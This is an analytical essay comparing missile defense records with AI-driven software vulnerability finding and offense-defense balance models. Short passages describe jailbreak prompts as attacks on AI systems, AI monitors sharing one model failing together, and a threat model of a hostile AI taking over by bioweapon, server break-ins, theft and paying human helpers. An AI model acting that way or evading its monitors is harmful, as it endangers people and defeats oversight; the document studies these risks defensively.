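GMD could improve in the same way, because money and time would solve its quality and testing problems. Better quality control would raise each interceptor's hit rate, and more tests would expose shared design flaws like the vibration problem. The agency could also test against several targets at once, use harder decoys and restore funding for its simulation.

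Other gaps in testing would remain no matter who ran the program. A 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in space, so the agency can't test its radars and kill vehicles in the conditions that a nuclear attack might create. Safety rules prevent it from flying a target along a real ICBM's full path toward an American city. It can model decoys on its best intelligence about North Korea's, but DOT&E says new threats are appearing faster than the agency can build targets and models to represent them.

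The Navy tests its Trident submarine missile about five times a year and can be fairly confident that the next one will work, because each missile has much the same job as the last. A missile defense could be tested as often and still face an attack unlike any it was tested against, because the attacker can change its missiles and decoys after the latest test.

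## What missile defense has achieved in combat

Unlike GMD, regional defenses have repeatedly faced real attacks. Since 2023, Patriot, THAAD and their Israeli counterparts have shot down hundreds of ballistic missiles over Ukraine, Israel and the Persian Gulf. Their record is the best evidence that missile defense can work. But governments publish success rates during wars and rarely explain what they counted.

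The success rate claimed for Patriot in its first war later fell sharply. Iraq fired nearly 90 modified Scuds at Israel and Saudi Arabia in early 1991, and President George H. W. Bush said that Patriot had intercepted 41 of the 42 it engaged. The Army later lowered its claim to about 70 percent in Saudi Arabia and 40 percent in Israel. In 1992 Congress's auditors found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of engagements. A Patriot could explode close to a Scud without stopping the warhead. The Scuds also tended to break up as they re-entered the atmosphere, and the debris acted as decoys around the warhead. The Army later adopted PAC-3, an interceptor that destroys its target by hitting it.

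Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, has an easier job because it defends against short-range rockets, and its computer filters out those heading for open ground. In May 2021 militants in Gaza fired more than 4,000 rockets in eleven days, and Israel claimed to have stopped about 90 percent of those it engaged. The BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* describes 90 percent as the usual interception rate against such rockets.

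Ukraine received Patriots in April 2023 and soon reported shooting down Kinzhals, air-launched ballistic missiles that Russia had advertised as unstoppable. Ukraine's results have varied widely since then. The Financial Times reported, based on Ukrainian air force data, that the interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from 37 percent in August 2025 to 6 percent in September. Russia had apparently modified its missiles so that they maneuvered in the last seconds of flight.

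### Iran's two attacks in 2024

In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones at Israel, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025). Israel said that it and its allies had stopped 99 percent of them. About nine ballistic missiles hit. An interception rate is a simple fraction, but the result depends heavily on the bottom number:

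interception rate = threats stopped ÷ threats counted

Nine of the 320 drones and missiles hit, a leakage rate of about 3 percent. Most of those weapons were slow, however, and counting only the 120 ballistic missiles raises the rate to 7.5 percent. About half of the ballistic missiles malfunctioned, according to the BESA Center, and those shouldn't count as interceptions. Excluding them leaves roughly 60 missiles and a leakage rate of 15 percent. The defense did well by any of these measures.

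On October 1, 2024, Iran left out the slow weapons and fired about 200 ballistic missiles in a coordinated attack. Israeli officials counted about 180, and Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* suggests that the rest may have failed. About a quarter of the 180 hit (44 or 45 missiles), and 32 of those struck a single airbase, Nevatim. The Foreign Policy Research Institute attributes this to saturation, meaning that Iran sent more missiles at once than the defense could handle. The Israelis had no time to reload their launchers.

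Even so, the attack achieved little. One missile directly hit a hardened F-35 shelter, but Iran damaged only a handful of hangars at Nevatim and no aircraft.

### Several rates for one war

Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel during the 12-day war of June 2025. The Israeli military reported interception rates of 90 to 95 percent during the war and put the rate at 86 percent after it ended, according to Ynetnews' *This is how Iran penetrated Israel's air defenses during the war*.

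How successful missile defense appears depends heavily on what is counted. CNN's *US Used About a Quarter of its High-End Missile Interceptors* cites an independent estimate by JINSA, a Washington think tank, that Iran launched 574 missiles, THAAD and Israel's Arrow interceptors shot down 201, and 57 hit populated areas.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of launched missiles that didn't hit a populated area | (574 − 57) ÷ 574 | 90% |
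| Share stopped, counting only missiles that THAAD and Arrow shot down or that hit populated areas | 201 ÷ (201 + 57) | 78% |
| Share of launched missiles that THAAD and Arrow shot down | 201 ÷ 574 | 35% |

Missiles that malfunctioned or fell in the desert count as successes for the defense in the 90 percent figure and as failures in the 35 percent figure. The 78 percent figure comes closest to an interception rate for threatening missiles, but it leaves out intercepts by other weapons, such as the Navy's SM-3.

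A government could instead count only the missiles it engaged. That is a fair measure of how well the interceptors work, but it leaves out missiles that got through because nobody fired at them. A defense running out of interceptors could keep a high success rate by this measure while more and more missiles landed.

It is unclear which missiles the official 86 percent interception rate covers. FDD (2025), another Washington think tank, describes it as a share of all missiles launched, but that would mean about 77 of 550 got through, and outside counts of the hits range from 50 to 64. The Israeli Defense Ministry may have counted only missiles it considered threatening.

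The interception rate also fell as the war went on. JINSA estimated that 8 percent of missiles got through in the first week, 16 percent in the second half of the war and 25 percent on the last day. Analysts suggested to CNN that Iran had shifted its fire from military targets to cities, where the defenses were thinner, and had begun using more sophisticated missiles.

Israeli air strikes were part of the reason overall leakage was low. They destroyed launchers and sealed the tunnels where Iran stored its missiles, so Iran couldn't fire everything it had at once. No attack in June was as large as the one in October 2024, and the smaller attacks were easier to intercept.

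The strikes killed 28 civilians. The Defense Ministry estimated that its interceptors had prevented more than $15 billion in property damage, while the Foreign Policy Research Institute estimated that the American and Israeli interceptors cost $2.7 billion to $4.7 billion. The ministry had an incentive to estimate high, but its figure would have to be more than three times too high for the interceptors to have cost more than the damage they prevented. This comparison doesn't count the lives saved.

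### The war that began in February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and fought for 39 days before a ceasefire. Iran fired about 650 ballistic missiles at Israel in that time, according to Israeli military figures in The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles?* (2026). The missiles killed 20 people in Israel and four Palestinians in the West Bank, and injured about 7,000.

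The Israeli military claimed a 92 percent interception rate against the first 400 or so Iranian missiles (Lappin, *Despite cluster challenge, Israel maintains high interception rate against Iranian missiles*). The defense analyst Federico Borsari told The New Arab that Israel had released too little data for a confident assessment. About half of the missiles carried cluster warheads, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. An interceptor has to reach the missile before the warhead opens. If it doesn't, it isn't obvious whether to count one leak or dozens.

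Iran also fired at the Gulf states and the American bases there. By March 10, the United Arab Emirates claimed to have stopped 99 percent of missiles and 94 percent of drones (Armstrong 2026, *Michael Armstrong discusses how missile use has shaped the current war*). It reported attacks by 1,835 drones, so at that rate about 110 would have got through. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* notes that the United States hasn't independently verified the Gulf states' figures, but finds them consistent with what Ukraine achieves when it has enough air defenses.

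High interception rates didn't prevent extensive damage. Iranian strikes damaged or destroyed hundreds of buildings and structures at American bases in eight countries, according to Peck (2026), in *Iranian strikes damaged hundreds of US military buildings, dozens of aircraft*. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists seven American service members killed in action and 417 wounded by June 30. Yet Park judges, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, that the attacks didn't reduce American and allied operations, and for a military commander that is a success.

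### Running short of interceptors

The defenders achieved these results by firing interceptors that take years to replace. In June 2025 the United States fired more than 150 THAADs and about 80 SM-3s, according to reports cited in CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*, though the lowest estimate for THAAD is about 100. CSIS found that manufacturers had delivered 534 THAADs to the United States, so 150 was more than a quarter of the total. The Pentagon's next budget request covered 37 more.

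The 2026 war used more, but estimates of the number conflict. The table combines an April CSIS study, summarized in Small Wars Journal's *Part 3* (2026), with JINSA's *July 2026 Munitions Report* (2026) and newer CSIS figures reported by Korte (2026).

| Estimate | Period covered | THAADs used | Patriots used |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, April | First 39 days | 190–290 of 360 | 1,060–1,430 of 2,330 |
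| JINSA, July | First 39 days | About 200 | About 1,200 |
| CSIS, July | To late July | 174–218 of 452 | About 1,500–1,570 of 2,330 |

The July figures for CSIS are the prewar stock minus its estimate of what was left, on the assumption that its starting figure for Patriot hadn't changed.

The Pentagon doesn't publish these numbers, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran* points out, so analysts infer them from budget documents and reports by Gulf governments. The two starting figures for THAAD probably differ because older budget documents showed no deliveries to American forces until 2027, while Park, in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, found that newer ones listed earlier orders as already arriving.

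Reports of how much of the US THAAD stockpile was used differ widely depending on the starting figure. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a report that the United States had fired more than 200 THAAD interceptors in defense of Israel, about half its inventory. In August, Israel National News' *Iran war drained US THAAD and Patriot missile stocks* (2026) relayed a CNN report that nearly 80 percent were gone. The top of CSIS's April range, 290 out of 360, is also about 80 percent.

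The estimated number of Patriot interceptors used rose between April and July, mainly because fighting resumed after the ceasefire. THAAD stocks stayed level over the same period, according to ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026). The newest detailed count, from late July, is 759 to 827 Patriots and 234 to 278 THAADs remaining. An American official told ABC News that the figures roughly matched estimated use. In September President Trump said the country had more munitions than it could ever use, although the Pentagon's inspector general had described "strategic inventory shortfalls."

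Production is much slower than wartime use. Lockheed Martin makes about 96 THAAD interceptors a year, so the first 39 days of the war used two to three years of output. It makes about 650 Patriot interceptors a year and half go to allies, so replacing those fired in the same 39 days would take more than three years of the American share. The company plans to raise capacity to 400 THAADs and 2,000 Patriots a year, but interceptors in the 2027 budget request won't begin to arrive until 2029. Two months before the war, the Army's chief of staff warned that the shortage would last into 2030, according to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* (2026).

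The interceptors in CSIS's April estimate cost about $7 billion to $10 billion, at $15.5 million per THAAD and $3.9 million per Patriot. Congress can find that much money, but Park argues that the main constraint is now the supply of finished interceptors.

Shortages also affect how well a defense performs, because commanders start choosing which missiles to engage and which interceptors to use. By late March Israel was reportedly saving its Arrow interceptors and relying more on cheaper ones. Ynet (2026), an Israeli news site, reported that a missile hit a building in Beit Shemesh and killed nine people after several interceptors failed to stop it. Officials said that an Arrow would have had a much better chance, but the air force hadn't fired one. The strike came at the very start of the war, so it isn't clear that scarcity was the reason.

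### Why an ICBM is harder to stop

A missile fired from Iran reaches Israel at roughly 3 to 4 km per second, while an ICBM warhead arrives at about 7 km per second. The lower speed gives a terminal interceptor more time and lets it protect a larger area. Regional defenses also have much less to protect, since the United States is more than 400 times the size of Israel, and Patriot batteries in the Gulf mostly have to cover particular bases, cities and oil facilities.

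Patriot and some of the Israeli interceptors work inside the atmosphere, where light decoys are much less of a problem for them. Arrow 3 and SM-3, however, hit their targets in space, as GMD has to. Their successes are evidence that hitting a missile in space is possible in combat. They are weaker evidence that interceptors can tell warheads from decoys, since there is no good public record of Iran hiding its warheads among convincing balloons.

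The defenders didn't need many shots per target. JINSA credits THAAD with almost half of the 201 intercepts in June 2025. If the United States fired 150 THAAD interceptors, it used about one and a half for each missile destroyed, compared with the four or five per object expected for GMD.

### The same rate with a different warhead

The same interception rate can be a success or a failure depending on what the missiles carry. The BESA Center notes that Israel's interception rate against Iranian missiles, 86 percent, was close to its usual 90 percent against rockets, but the missiles did far more damage because their warheads were heavier. Armstrong calculates that there were 5.1 deaths in Israel per hundred arriving missiles in 2025 and 4.1 in 2026. These rates are four to 40 times those from rockets in earlier conflicts.

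The expected harm from an attack is:

harm = missiles fired × leakage × harm per hit

By JINSA's count, 574 missiles were fired in June 2025, about 10 percent got through, and 28 people died, or roughly one for every two hits. If each hit had instead been a nuclear explosion that killed a million people, keeping expected deaths to 28 would have meant letting through only about one missile in 20 million, a far lower rate than any system in this record has achieved.

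A defender can also reduce the damage each hit does. Dispersed aircraft and concrete shelters kept the Nevatim air base working after 32 missiles got through, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute argues that such measures are cheaper than more interceptors. Shelters would also save some people from a nuclear explosion, but the city would still be destroyed.

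## When defense gains as both sides spend more

The United States is buying more interceptors after its wars with Iran, and Iran can build more missiles. AI will also make attackers and defenders more capable at the same time. Which side gains depends on the kind of contest.

The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending, usually measured by what each side must spend to prevail. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied how it shifts when both sides increase their investments together. For missiles they use a standard formula. The attacker fires A missiles, the defender spreads D interceptors evenly among them, and each interceptor has a probability P of hitting:

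missiles getting through = A × (1 − P)^(D ÷ A)

At GMD's 55 percent hit rate, a defender who fires 40 interceptors at ten warheads lets through an average of 0.4 warheads, or 4 percent. If both sides have ten times as many, the defender still lets through 4 percent, but that is now about four warheads, so the defender is worse off despite matching the attacker's increase.

Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that a warship under attack could escape this problem by surrounding itself with interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

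### When the attacker runs out of openings

Higher spending by both sides can help the defender if the attacker has a limited number of routes. In 1940 Germany invaded France by going around the Maginot Line, a chain of French fortifications that didn't cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much, because France could have closed the gap and left the larger German army no other gap to use.

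They apply the same reasoning to software. Attackers look for zero days, which are flaws that a program's makers and users don't know about. Suppose a program has ten flaws, nobody adds new ones, and the two sides search independently. Then:

expected zero days = flaws the attacker finds × share of flaws the defender misses

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero days |
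|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search more, the attacker benefits at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further searching by both helps the defender.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern: (1) full protection at any one point stops an attack there, (2) the defender can fully protect every point, (3) the attacker can find gaps at lower levels of spending, and (4) the whole attack fails if it fails at every point. Missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition. Defense against drone swarms might, since defending drones can hover in place and take on several attackers in turn, but this is far from certain.

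AI systems are getting very good at both finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), so both sides are moving down the table. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-term effect of such tools was ambiguous. Similar tools may find the same flaws, which could help defenders early on because they can patch any flaw that both sides find.

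### When new flaws keep appearing

The table assumes a fixed number of flaws and instant repairs. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) examines the first assumption for attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It proves that repeated testing and repair will eventually block every attack in a finite set, as long as testers always have some chance of finding each remaining attack, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. But a system that accepts longer inputs also accepts new attacks. If the set keeps growing, the defender may eventually block each attack and still always have another one open.

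Repairs also take time. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models attackers who gather around a flaw until the defender patches it. In the model, the average number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if the defender's rate of finding flaws and its spare patching capacity both exceed the attackers' growth rate.

Suppose each active attacker draws in others at a rate of three a month, and attackers finish and leave at a rate of two a month, for a net growth rate of one. The defender finds flaws at a rate of 1.5 a month. It can patch four a month while one new flaw appears, which leaves a spare capacity of three. The defender is ahead because its discovery rate and its spare capacity both exceed the attackers' net growth rate.

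Now AI doubles the rates of recruiting, finding and patching. The attackers' growth rate rises from one to four, because they still leave at the old rate. Spare patching capacity rises to seven, but the defender falls behind because it finds flaws at a rate of only three. In an example from Cosandal and colleagues, discovery similarly becomes the bottleneck even though AI improves both sides by the same factor.

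The average becomes infinite in their model because a few flaws stay hidden for a very long time and attract enormous numbers of attackers. In a second version, attackers gradually lose interest, so the average stays finite. That version seems more realistic over long periods, but a defender could still suffer a lot of damage before interest fades.

### How a defender's spending can help the attacker

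These models assume that a defense works equally well however much the attacker studies it. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, May 2026) drops that assumption. The discount is the effectiveness that defensive AI loses as the attacker's AI adapts to it. If a bank relies on a program to detect fraud, for example, criminals will use AI to find transactions that the program misses.

Bono compares the two sides with a ratio:

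R = rise in the chance of a breach from one more unit of attacking AI ÷ fall in that chance from one more unit of defensive AI

If both sides increase their spending by the same small amount, a breach becomes less likely when R is below 1 and more likely when R is above 1.

The units measure how much AI each side deploys, not what it costs. The cost-exchange ratio is R times the price of a unit of defense, divided by the price of a unit of attack. If a defender's units cost three times as much as the attacker's, an R of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1.5, and the defender still fails Nitze's test of cost-effectiveness at the margin.

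R also changes as the defender invests. In one version of the model, before the attacker has deployed any AI:

R = starting R + (attack strength + adaptation rate) × defender's investment

Attack strength is how much the first unit of attacking AI improves the attacker's odds, and the adaptation rate is how quickly that AI wears down the defense. If R starts at 0.5, with an attack strength of 0.5 and an adaptation rate of 0.2, one unit of defensive AI raises R to 1.2. R rises partly because each further unit of defense achieves less, and partly because the attacker gains more from learning to evade a defense that now provides more of the protection.

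The defender can still benefit from its spending when R is higher. In this example, that unit of defense cuts a 20 percent chance of a breach to about 11 percent if the attacker doesn't respond. But the next round of spending by both sides will favor the attacker.

### Shared warnings and shared blind spots

Most organizations have many places to defend, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. Bono calls these attack surfaces. If a fixed team of analysts has to divide its attention equally among N of them, the starting R becomes:

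R = R for one surface × N ÷ (1 + c × (N − 1))

Here c is how much a warning on one surface helps the defender detect attacks on the others, from 0 for no help to 1 for as much help as a warning on the same surface. With ten surfaces that each have an R of 0.5 alone, the overall R is 5 if the defender shares no warnings between them. It falls to about 0.9 if c is 0.5, and to 0.5 if c is 1, so full sharing cancels the attacker's advantage from having more places to try.

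Sharing helps less against an attack on a single surface, which leaves no trail on the others, and Bono expects good sharing to push determined attackers toward such simple attacks. It also helps less when an attacker compromises a software supplier, because the attack can spread to customers automatically and shared warnings help only with what the attacker does next. Warnings shared between organizations would reveal larger campaigns, but Bono expects them to share too little because each organization bears the burden of its own contribution while everyone benefits.

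Correlated mistakes weaken a layered defense, even though correlated warnings help it. If several AI monitors use the same underlying model and 5 percent of attacks fool that model, at least 5 percent get through, no matter how many copies the defender adds. The same kind of common-cause failure limited the value of extra GMD interceptors. Bono's formula for the overall chance of a breach omits this problem because it treats the surfaces as failing independently. The system that shares warnings could also become a common point of failure if an attacker fed it false ones.

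The model also simplifies by having one attacker and one defender, making all the surfaces alike, and taking the amount of sharing as given instead of counting what it costs. It assumes that attackers can't wear down a defense too quickly. Bono ran simulations to check how the contest settles but didn't test the model on data from real attacks. The model helps work out what would favor each side, but nobody can use it yet to tell whether R is above or below 1 for an actual bank or hospital.

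### Choosing technologies that favor defense

If the balance depends partly on which technologies people build, they can try to build the ones that help defenders more. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, calls this d/acc, for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines an outbreak in 2042 that ends within two months. Only about 60 percent of people wear masks when a pocket tester detects the virus and stay home when infected, but air filters have already slowed its spread, so that is enough for the virus to die out. An air filter protects people from many viruses and is hard to use as a weapon.

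Buterin also has a political reason for favoring such tools. When attacking is easy, frightened people may accept a strong protector who then keeps power permanently, so he wants defenses that work without anyone needing to trust the people in charge. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*, he has more recently promoted using AI to help with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that code does what its programmers specified.

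*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more centralized plan, in which governments find out what the worst people could do with the most advanced AI, develop countermeasures and pay for preparedness. A coalition led by the United States and Britain would do this with private companies, which have most of the money and expertise. They would also deliberately build some dangerous AI models to learn how to counter them, much as vaccine researchers work with dangerous pathogens.

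Buterin would worry about that much power at the center, because he thinks such power is often a source of risk itself. But Zelikow and colleagues have a good reason for involving governments, since companies lack classified information about threats and are unlikely to profit from studying the worst ones. Buterin faces a similar difficulty. He accepts that many open defensive projects can't support themselves as businesses and need public funding.

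The criticism Buterin found most compelling is that there may not be enough time. If AI far more capable than people arrives within about six years, good defenses won't be enough, and governments will also have to slow the dangerous technology. In response, he first proposed making people legally liable for harm, possibly including the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. If that proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. He describes both measures as stopgaps.

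A partial shift toward defense might also backfire. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because they then have to arm heavily and the wars that still happen are large. In that model, reducing a very large offensive advantage to a moderate one could leave both states worse off.

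### One opening may be enough

A defender who has improved most of its defenses may still lose through the one it neglected. If a country must defend 100 separate openings and has a 99 percent chance of holding each one, it has only a 37 percent chance of holding them all. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025) applies this reasoning to an AI trying to take over the world. If the AI could succeed with an extremely deadly biological weapon, excellent cybersecurity wouldn't prevent the takeover.

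*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn 2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders. One list includes the argument that attackers need only one success, and the other that they must penetrate every defense. Both can be true, because an attacker can try many openings but must get through every layer at one of them to succeed. If each of 100 openings has one layer with a 99 percent chance of holding, adding a second, equally reliable layer to each would raise the chance of stopping every attack from 37 to 99 percent. That gain would require the two layers to fail independently and every opening to have both.

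*The dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the concern that nobody guarantees defensive AI will protect everyone or find every attack route before an attacker does.

Defenders also have to obey the law. Otto and SammyDMartin point out that a hostile AI could break into servers, steal money and pay people to help it. A private security company has few rights outside its clients' systems, and a police AI could act only within its own country and after someone had broken the law. Defenders do gain some advantages from legitimacy, such as public trust, lawful funding and help from the authorities. Otto and SammyDMartin conclude that the overall balance is uncertain, and Lohn finds no single answer even for cyber conflict.

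The objection is strongest when a single successful attack is decisive. A company can often recover from one break-in, so it may not need to close every opening at once.

### Five questions to ask of any defense

Which of these arguments applies depends on what a defense has to do. Five questions help determine which one applies, and for missile defense the record makes the answers fairly clear.

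1. Can the defender reuse it at no cost? Radars and software can serve again, but an interceptor works only once.

2. Must it tell threats from harmless things? Yes, and in midcourse this is the central problem. It is easier during boost and late in the terminal phase.

3. How much leakage can the defender tolerate? Almost none if each warhead could destroy a city, but much more if the defender is protecting missile silos, or an air base under conventional attack.

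4. Can anyone test it realistically? Regional defenses have had realistic tests in war. Defenses against ICBMs have not, and even much harder flight tests might not reproduce an enemy's decoys.

5. How fast can the attacker adapt? Sometimes within weeks, as Russia apparently did with the missiles it fires at Ukraine. New ICBMs and convincing decoys take years, but so do new kill vehicles and interceptor satellites.

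## AI for finding and fixing software flaws

Defensive AI has had its largest trial so far in software. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organizations. About 50 partners used it on their own products in a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic also ran it on open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Within about a month the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A later survey of some partners put the total for April to July at 129,000 or more, including minor flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

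Finding a flaw protects nobody until the people who run the software install a patch that removes it. AI speeds up some of the steps in between much more than others.

### One flaw from discovery to installation

One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, ready-made code that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and so run a fake bank site that looked genuine.

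Mythos found the flaw by searching the code, the step that AI has sped up most. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, found that the number of serious flaws recorded together by 21 organizations was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so part of the increase may be due to more searching rather than a better model.

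Someone then has to confirm that the flaw is real. Mythos helped with this too, by writing a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for wolfSSL. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests of hacking skill, most of which measure exploit writing, and placed Mythos seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90 percent confidence interval, 3 to 13 months). The review was less conclusive about how much better Mythos was at finding flaws, but it found that Mythos raised fewer false alarms, which saves people time.

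People still do much of the checking. Anthropic's staff or one of six outside security firms reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, checks that nobody has already fixed it, and writes a report for the program's maintainers. Early users of Mythos and of a similar OpenAI model also had to direct the models and check their work, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

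Maintainers design a repair and test whether the rest of the program still works. For serious flaws that Mythos found, a patch took two weeks on average. By convention, the finder then waits about 45 more days before publishing the details, to give users time to update.

The wolfSSL patch is out, but releasing it didn't update the billions of devices that use the code. Each manufacturer has to put the fix into its own update, and the owner then has to install it. Some equipment is too old to get updates at all. *Cyber chief* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organizations exposed to weaknesses that AI can now uncover.

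### Repairs in 45 minutes

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had already tested how much of this work could run without people. In August 2025, seven teams competed in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge with systems that had to find and patch flaws on their own. The organizers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. The teams found 54 of them and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per patch, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

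Those counts mean the systems found 77 percent of the planted flaws and patched 61 percent. DARPA's results page gives 86 and 68 percent, which would fit the same counts divided by 63 planted flaws instead of 70. Either way, the systems had improved a lot since the semifinal a year earlier, when they found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. Each successful task cost about $152, while companies pay outside researchers from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a flaw.

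The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reported that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs and none of the six in C programs. Six is a small number, and maintainers had found and patched one of those flaws in parallel, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. The C result still matters because much of the internet's basic software is written in C.

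A competition is also easier than maintenance, because the maintainer of a real program has to decide whether a change fits the program's design and then deal with the consequences for years. According to TNW (2026), Anthropic let more companies scan their code with Mythos 5, the successor model, in August 2026, but a person still had to approve every patch.

### A growing pile of unpatched flaws

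Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The table compares the November 2 count with late-May figures from Anthropic's first update and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
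| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates maintainers received about 650 reports a month and released about 100 patches. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent them nothing more. Some maintainers have asked the company to slow down.

Candidate flaws also wait for human review before they are reported. By November the outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates, and Anthropic says this step sets the pace. Anthropic is putting $35 million into a fund for open-source security, with grants for patching widely used projects and for automating the work.

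The real backlog is probably smaller than 4,458. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some are false alarms, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Some flaws are also less serious than they looked. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way (Garrity 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

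Garrity, Glasswing's most persistent critic, works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that Anthropic's detailed ledger marks only 217 flaws as fixed and more than 1,600 as duplicates. The 217 is probably too low, because Garrity has traced 442 published flaw records to Anthropic. But he is right that the company's figures don't agree with each other. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complains that Anthropic won't release enough detail for outsiders to judge.

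Garrity also points out that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws. The flaws may not have been much use to attackers, or defenders may have fixed them before attackers could use them, so the low number doesn't settle whether Glasswing prevented many attacks.

Companies do better at fixing flaws in their own code, because they don't have to persuade a volunteer to make the work a priority. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Customers of Anthropic's commercial scanning tool, which used a weaker model than Mythos, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks.

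### Where a patch beats an interceptor

An interceptor can destroy at most one warhead, while a software patch protects every copy of a program on which it is installed, and each additional copy costs almost nothing to patch. The scanner can also be run again the next day for only the cost of computing. The main shortage is of people with time to review reports and write fixes, and their number can't be increased any faster than the supply of THAAD interceptors.

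A patch removes a software flaw permanently unless a later change brings it back. An enemy can follow an intercepted missile with an identical one, but once a flaw is patched, an attacker has to find a different one.

Before anyone depends on a patch, maintainers can test it under realistic conditions by running the exploit against the repaired program. A kill vehicle can't open a balloon to see whether it holds a warhead, but a security team can often run a suspected attack on a spare copy of the program to help tell a real flaw from a false alarm.

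Even so, false alarms make up a larger share of the reports as a program gets safer. Suppose each scan finds nine in ten of a program's real flaws and also raises 20 false alarms. If the program has 200 flaws, 180 of the 200 reports are correct. After the maintainers fix all but ten flaws, a scan produces nine correct reports and 20 false ones, so only 31 percent of the reports are correct.

Something similar has happened to curl, a data-transfer program that many people and several AI tools had already checked. A newer Anthropic service leaves more of the checking to a project's maintainers. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the 34 published reports from this service, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and had yet to assess the other nine. Across all projects, the outside firms judged 94 percent of the findings they reviewed to be valid.

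Most organizations can also tolerate some successful attacks. If an intruder destroys a company's data, the company can usually restore it from backups and carry on, though at some expense. Hospitals and power grids can tolerate less disruption, and backups can't undo the theft of secrets.

Software attackers adapt much faster than missile builders, though, and a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. Anyone who compares the old and new versions of a program can see what the maintainers changed and often work out what was wrong.

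### The delay after a patch comes out

From then on, attackers are racing against everyone who hasn't installed the patch. If a fixed share of the remaining systems installs it in each period, then:

share still exposed = 0.5^(days since release ÷ days for half of the remaining systems to install it)

Suppose an organization patches half of its remaining unpatched systems every 30 days. After one day, 98 percent of the systems are still exposed, and after 60 days, 25 percent are. The table compares this organization with one that patches ten times as fast.

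| Days since release | Exposed if half install every 30 days | Exposed if half install every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 79% |
| 7 | 85% | 20% |
| 14 | 72% | 4% |
| 30 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 60 | 25% | Almost none |

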